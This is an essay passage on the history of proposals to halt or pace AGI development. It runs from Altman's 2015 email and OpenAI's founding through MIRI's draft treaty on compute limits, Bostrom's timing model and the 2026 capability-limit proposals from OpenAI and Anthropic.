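On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would receive pay like that of a successful startup. The project would comply with and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Altman's email became public through Musk's later lawsuit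 against Altman and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

Altman's premise was the first of the five claims behind the early case against a halt, and his conclusion resembled the fifth. But the conclusion does not follow from the premise, because the money might do more good in safety research and a new competitor can make existing projects more reckless.

Suppose Google's AGI would be safe with probability *s* if nobody challenged it. A new laboratory has a probability *w* of finishing first and *t* of being safe if it does, but the competition lowers Google's chance of being safe by *d*. Founding the laboratory helps when

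*w* × *t* + (1 − *w*) × (*s* − *d*) > *s*.

With *s* at 50 per cent, *t* at 70 per cent and *d* at 5 percentage points, founding the new laboratory helps only if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of winning. If *d* is 10 points, it needs more than a 33 per cent chance. If the laboratory is no safer than Google, founding it can never help. In his email, Altman did not compare the two laboratories' safety or consider how Google might react.

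The email is good evidence that the belief in inevitability contributed to the founding of OpenAI, but it does not show that the belief came from the early AI risk thinkers. Altman had read Bostrom, and Muehlhauser had read Altman's drafts. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* says that Altman and Musk both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. But Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that people could still influence when an inevitable technology arrived, and Altman could have reached his premise just by watching companies compete. Altman also had other possible motives, since his job was to help people start companies. The email was a short message to a possible backer, and it cannot show whether he would have acted differently if he had thought a halt possible.

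Altman still supported regulation, but he soon put building a laboratory ahead of calling for it. In an email to Musk of 24 June, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he described a mission to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The two had also discussed a letter on regulation. Altman suggested releasing it once the laboratory was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off. He suspected that more people would support the letter after its release. Musk agreed to everything.

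Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that by 20 November the plan was for a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 and, at Musk's urging, spoke of an initial commitment of $1 billion. However, according to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

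Musk and Altman justified OpenAI by describing a future quite unlike the one Yudkowsky expected. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Altman said that "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people's goodness protects everyone from the few who are evil. He thought the real danger was a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. The essay objected that he and Musk were discussing who would use such an AI "as if it were a microwave", when it might not be usable by anyone. Their defence would work only if most AIs did what people wanted and no AI gained a decisive lead. In March Altman himself had written that what happened with the first superhuman machine seemed very important.

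OpenAI's founders soon worried about rivals. In February 2016 Musk wrote to the others that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant within six to nine months. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, was telling Musk that to build safe AGI they needed the best AI results each year and an overwhelming hardware advantage.

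## How the same people kept or changed their view (2016–2026)

OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI before less careful people did. Yudkowsky had once planned something similar, but by the early 2020s he no longer expected anyone to make AGI safe in time, and in 2023 he asked governments to stop everyone from building it.

### Yudkowsky asks for a shutdown

Few safety researchers advocated a slowdown until about 2022, when Katja Grace published an essay urging them to consider it. In June 2022, Yudkowsky still wrote in "AGI Ruin" that people could not just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs (the processors that train AI models) were everywhere.

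Nine months later he responded in *Time* to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. The passages quoted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a limit on training that would fall as algorithms improved. He said they should be willing to destroy a cluster by airstrike if a country outside the agreement built one. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

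The premise he most clearly gave up was his 2001 expectation that the public would panic. In 2023 he wrote that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the danger, tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He thought this saner than what he had heard from people in the industry in 20 years of trying to get them to take the danger seriously.

His proposal to track GPUs also departs from his 2008 argument that the raw materials for AI were in everybody's wristwatch. Frontier training now depends on scarce chips, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares to uranium and other fissile material. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people used to think nobody could regulate software that anyone might write on a laptop in a garage (openparliament.ca). He called the specialised hardware the main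 point where international regulation could intervene.

Yudkowsky still believed that a single defector could be fatal and that people would get only one attempt at a superhuman AI. The danger of a defector had led him to call a halt impossible in 2008, but in 2023 it led him to demand a halt without exceptions, backed by force.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the air strikes. One, who put the chance of doom below 20 per cent, thought bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. Another pointed out that Israel had destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian nuclear facility in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that both times a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the two cases were weak evidence about an attack on China.

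### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become the institute's top priority. MIRI's staff had grown more pessimistic about solving the safety problem in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to hold back frontier research for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended that research.

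The institute still thought such an agreement would be very hard to reach. In 2010 it had dismissed a treaty as difficult to enforce without asking whether Friendly AI was even harder. It now made that comparison and favored a treaty. After the 2023 warnings, policymakers and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI's staff expected. If governments were not ready to stop, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop later. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented publicly and argued that MIRI could contribute more through technical research that supported regulation.

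In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares asked for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. They do not want humanity to give up superintelligence forever, and suggest that people with genetically enhanced intelligence might one day guide the transition safely. In 2006 Yudkowsky had thought that waiting for such people would take too long, but the ban is meant to provide the time.

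### The draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI published a treaty that governments could adopt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these limits, counted in the arithmetic operations used to train a model:

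| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Computing clusters larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

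These limits are well below current practice. By 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each. The limits would let people keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale.

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed at which the regulation Hibbard proposed in 2003 would have begun to apply. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half speed, they would need about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the prohibited level, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a large model.

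Better algorithms would weaken the limits, because they get more ability out of the same number of operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year (an illustrative figure), the ceiling would have to fall by two-thirds each year to hold ability constant. After a little over four years it would have dropped from 10²⁴ to 10²², and the ban would cover everything that the treaty at first only monitored. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and on better AI chips. Inspectors would find this research much harder to police than a data centre, since a few people with an idea can begin it.

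Scher and colleagues kept the old argument that if only cautious people stop, others will carry on. They estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. They expected the two powers to bring in nearly every other state through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. As a last resort, participating countries could make targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Bostrom had suggested similar measures in 2002 against states that refused to regulate nanotechnology.

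In 2001 Yudkowsky objected that there was no "we" to relinquish AI. MIRI's draft needs two governments to act together, at least at first, because its executive council decides by unanimous consent. It also relies on inspectors being able to tell what chips are doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test that shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. MIRI's limits partly avoid this problem because inspectors would measure computation and would not have to predict how a model will behave.

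Scher and colleagues conceded that the agreement would give up useful AI, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course would. They also acknowledged the political will for it did not yet exist.

### Bostrom on surveillance and on timing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. States could hardly have confiscated all three. Yudkowsky had once made a similar point about the raw materials for AI.

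Bostrom still considered giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising", and thought that stopping all of it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He supported giving up particularly dangerous lines of work and restated his policy of differential technological development. He added that this policy can help to "buy a little time" even if every bad technology eventually arrives, but thought it would not protect people from a weapon that had no defence. In his view, a general solution would need very effective policing within states and strong governance among them.

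His most extreme example was a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while computers interpreted the recordings. He did not recommend it outright, and he left open whether the world is vulnerable in this way. He said almost nothing about the dangers of this surveillance because he thought people already understood them. He had already favoured more surveillance in 2002.

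His recent work on AI leans more towards speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they can expect another 40 years of life on average, and 1,400 if superintelligence goes well and ends ageing. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

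which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

People could also wait while safety improves. Let *p* be the risk of a launch today, and suppose that research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. With a yearly death rate of *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it, Bostrom finds that life expectancy is highest after a delay of

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

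or with no delay if this is negative. His figures for *m*₀ and *m*₁ are 1 ÷ 40 and 1 ÷ 1,400, which give these delays:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Waiting is often pointless if progress is very slow, and it need not be long if progress is very fast. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, launching is optimal under the formula once the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19 per cent. Scher and colleagues consider even 10 per cent unacceptable.

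Much of this disagreement comes from which people the model counts. Bostrom had put safety far ahead of speed in "Astronomical Waste", where he also counted future people. In his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set that kind of analysis aside for length and might never return to it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

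Bostrom and MIRI also differ about when safety research is most productive. Bostrom expects rapid progress in the first weeks and months after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore favors reaching AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In 2014 he had given strong reasons to expect the danger to decline over several decades of preparation. Yudkowsky does not think people can safely learn from a system that may kill them at the first mistake.

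Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong in many familiar ways, such as secret work, a hardware overhang and totalitarian enforcement. He also worries that a pause could exempt the military, or come too early and discredit a later one. He is most favourable to a leading developer using up its lead to take precautions, but notes that leads are now only a few months long. He can also imagine the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed time. He draws no firm policy conclusion.

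### Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yampolskiy

Ray Kurzweil did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In a statement that spring, he objected that its threshold, systems "more powerful than GPT-4", was too vague to apply. He also argued that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He cited AI's benefits for medicine, education and renewable energy, and wanted safety measures narrow enough not to hinder such research. He had answered Joy in much the same way in 2000.

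Ben Goertzel also opposed the pause, but because he thought language models could not become human-level AGI. He told AFP in May 2023 that they could not reason through many steps or invent things far outside their training data. In 2025 he replied to Yudkowsky and Soares that an AGI would not be a random choice from all possible minds, and that the way people raised and used it would shape its values. He wanted AGI to develop in decentralised networks that no company or government controlled. This was a move away from the central control of his AI nanny proposal, but he still believes that people should build AGI.

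Roman Yampolskiy, who had proposed review boards for AGI research in 2012, continued to favor restricting it. In a 2023 article with Tam Hunt, he called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom answers that surgery for a fatal illness is a better comparison, because everyone now alive will eventually die if nobody builds superintelligence.

### Later forms of differential development

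Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and three colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, from defensive ones, which protect people against its effects. Their third category was substitutes, which deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal. Substitutes make restraint easier because people have less to give up, but nobody has proposed a convincing substitute for AGI as a whole.

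Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more popular form in November 2023. He called it "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted to speed up protections that work without a central authority, such as secure software, better ventilation against airborne disease and faster vaccine production. He was largely concerned that attempts to control AI would concentrate power.

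In January 2025 he accepted that this might not be enough if superintelligence came soon. He suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. For example, industrial AI chips could require weekly authorisation from several international bodies. His policy, which began as an alternative to a halt, had come to include a temporary one. Scher and colleagues list early investment in defence among the plans they reject, because they think nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

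### The companies building it

Many of those trying to build AGI still believe that someone else will build it if they don't. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because AGI would be built even without him. Dario Amodei, who discussed strategy with MIRI in 2013 and now leads Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

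Sam Altman has moved some way from the view in his 2015 email that almost certainly nobody could stop AI. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

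They suggested measuring perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. He also argued that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

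Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in ability, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This weakens the case for an agreement that limits only the size of training runs, and supports MIRI's decision to restrict research as well. But Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a limit on chips could slow the search for better algorithms too.
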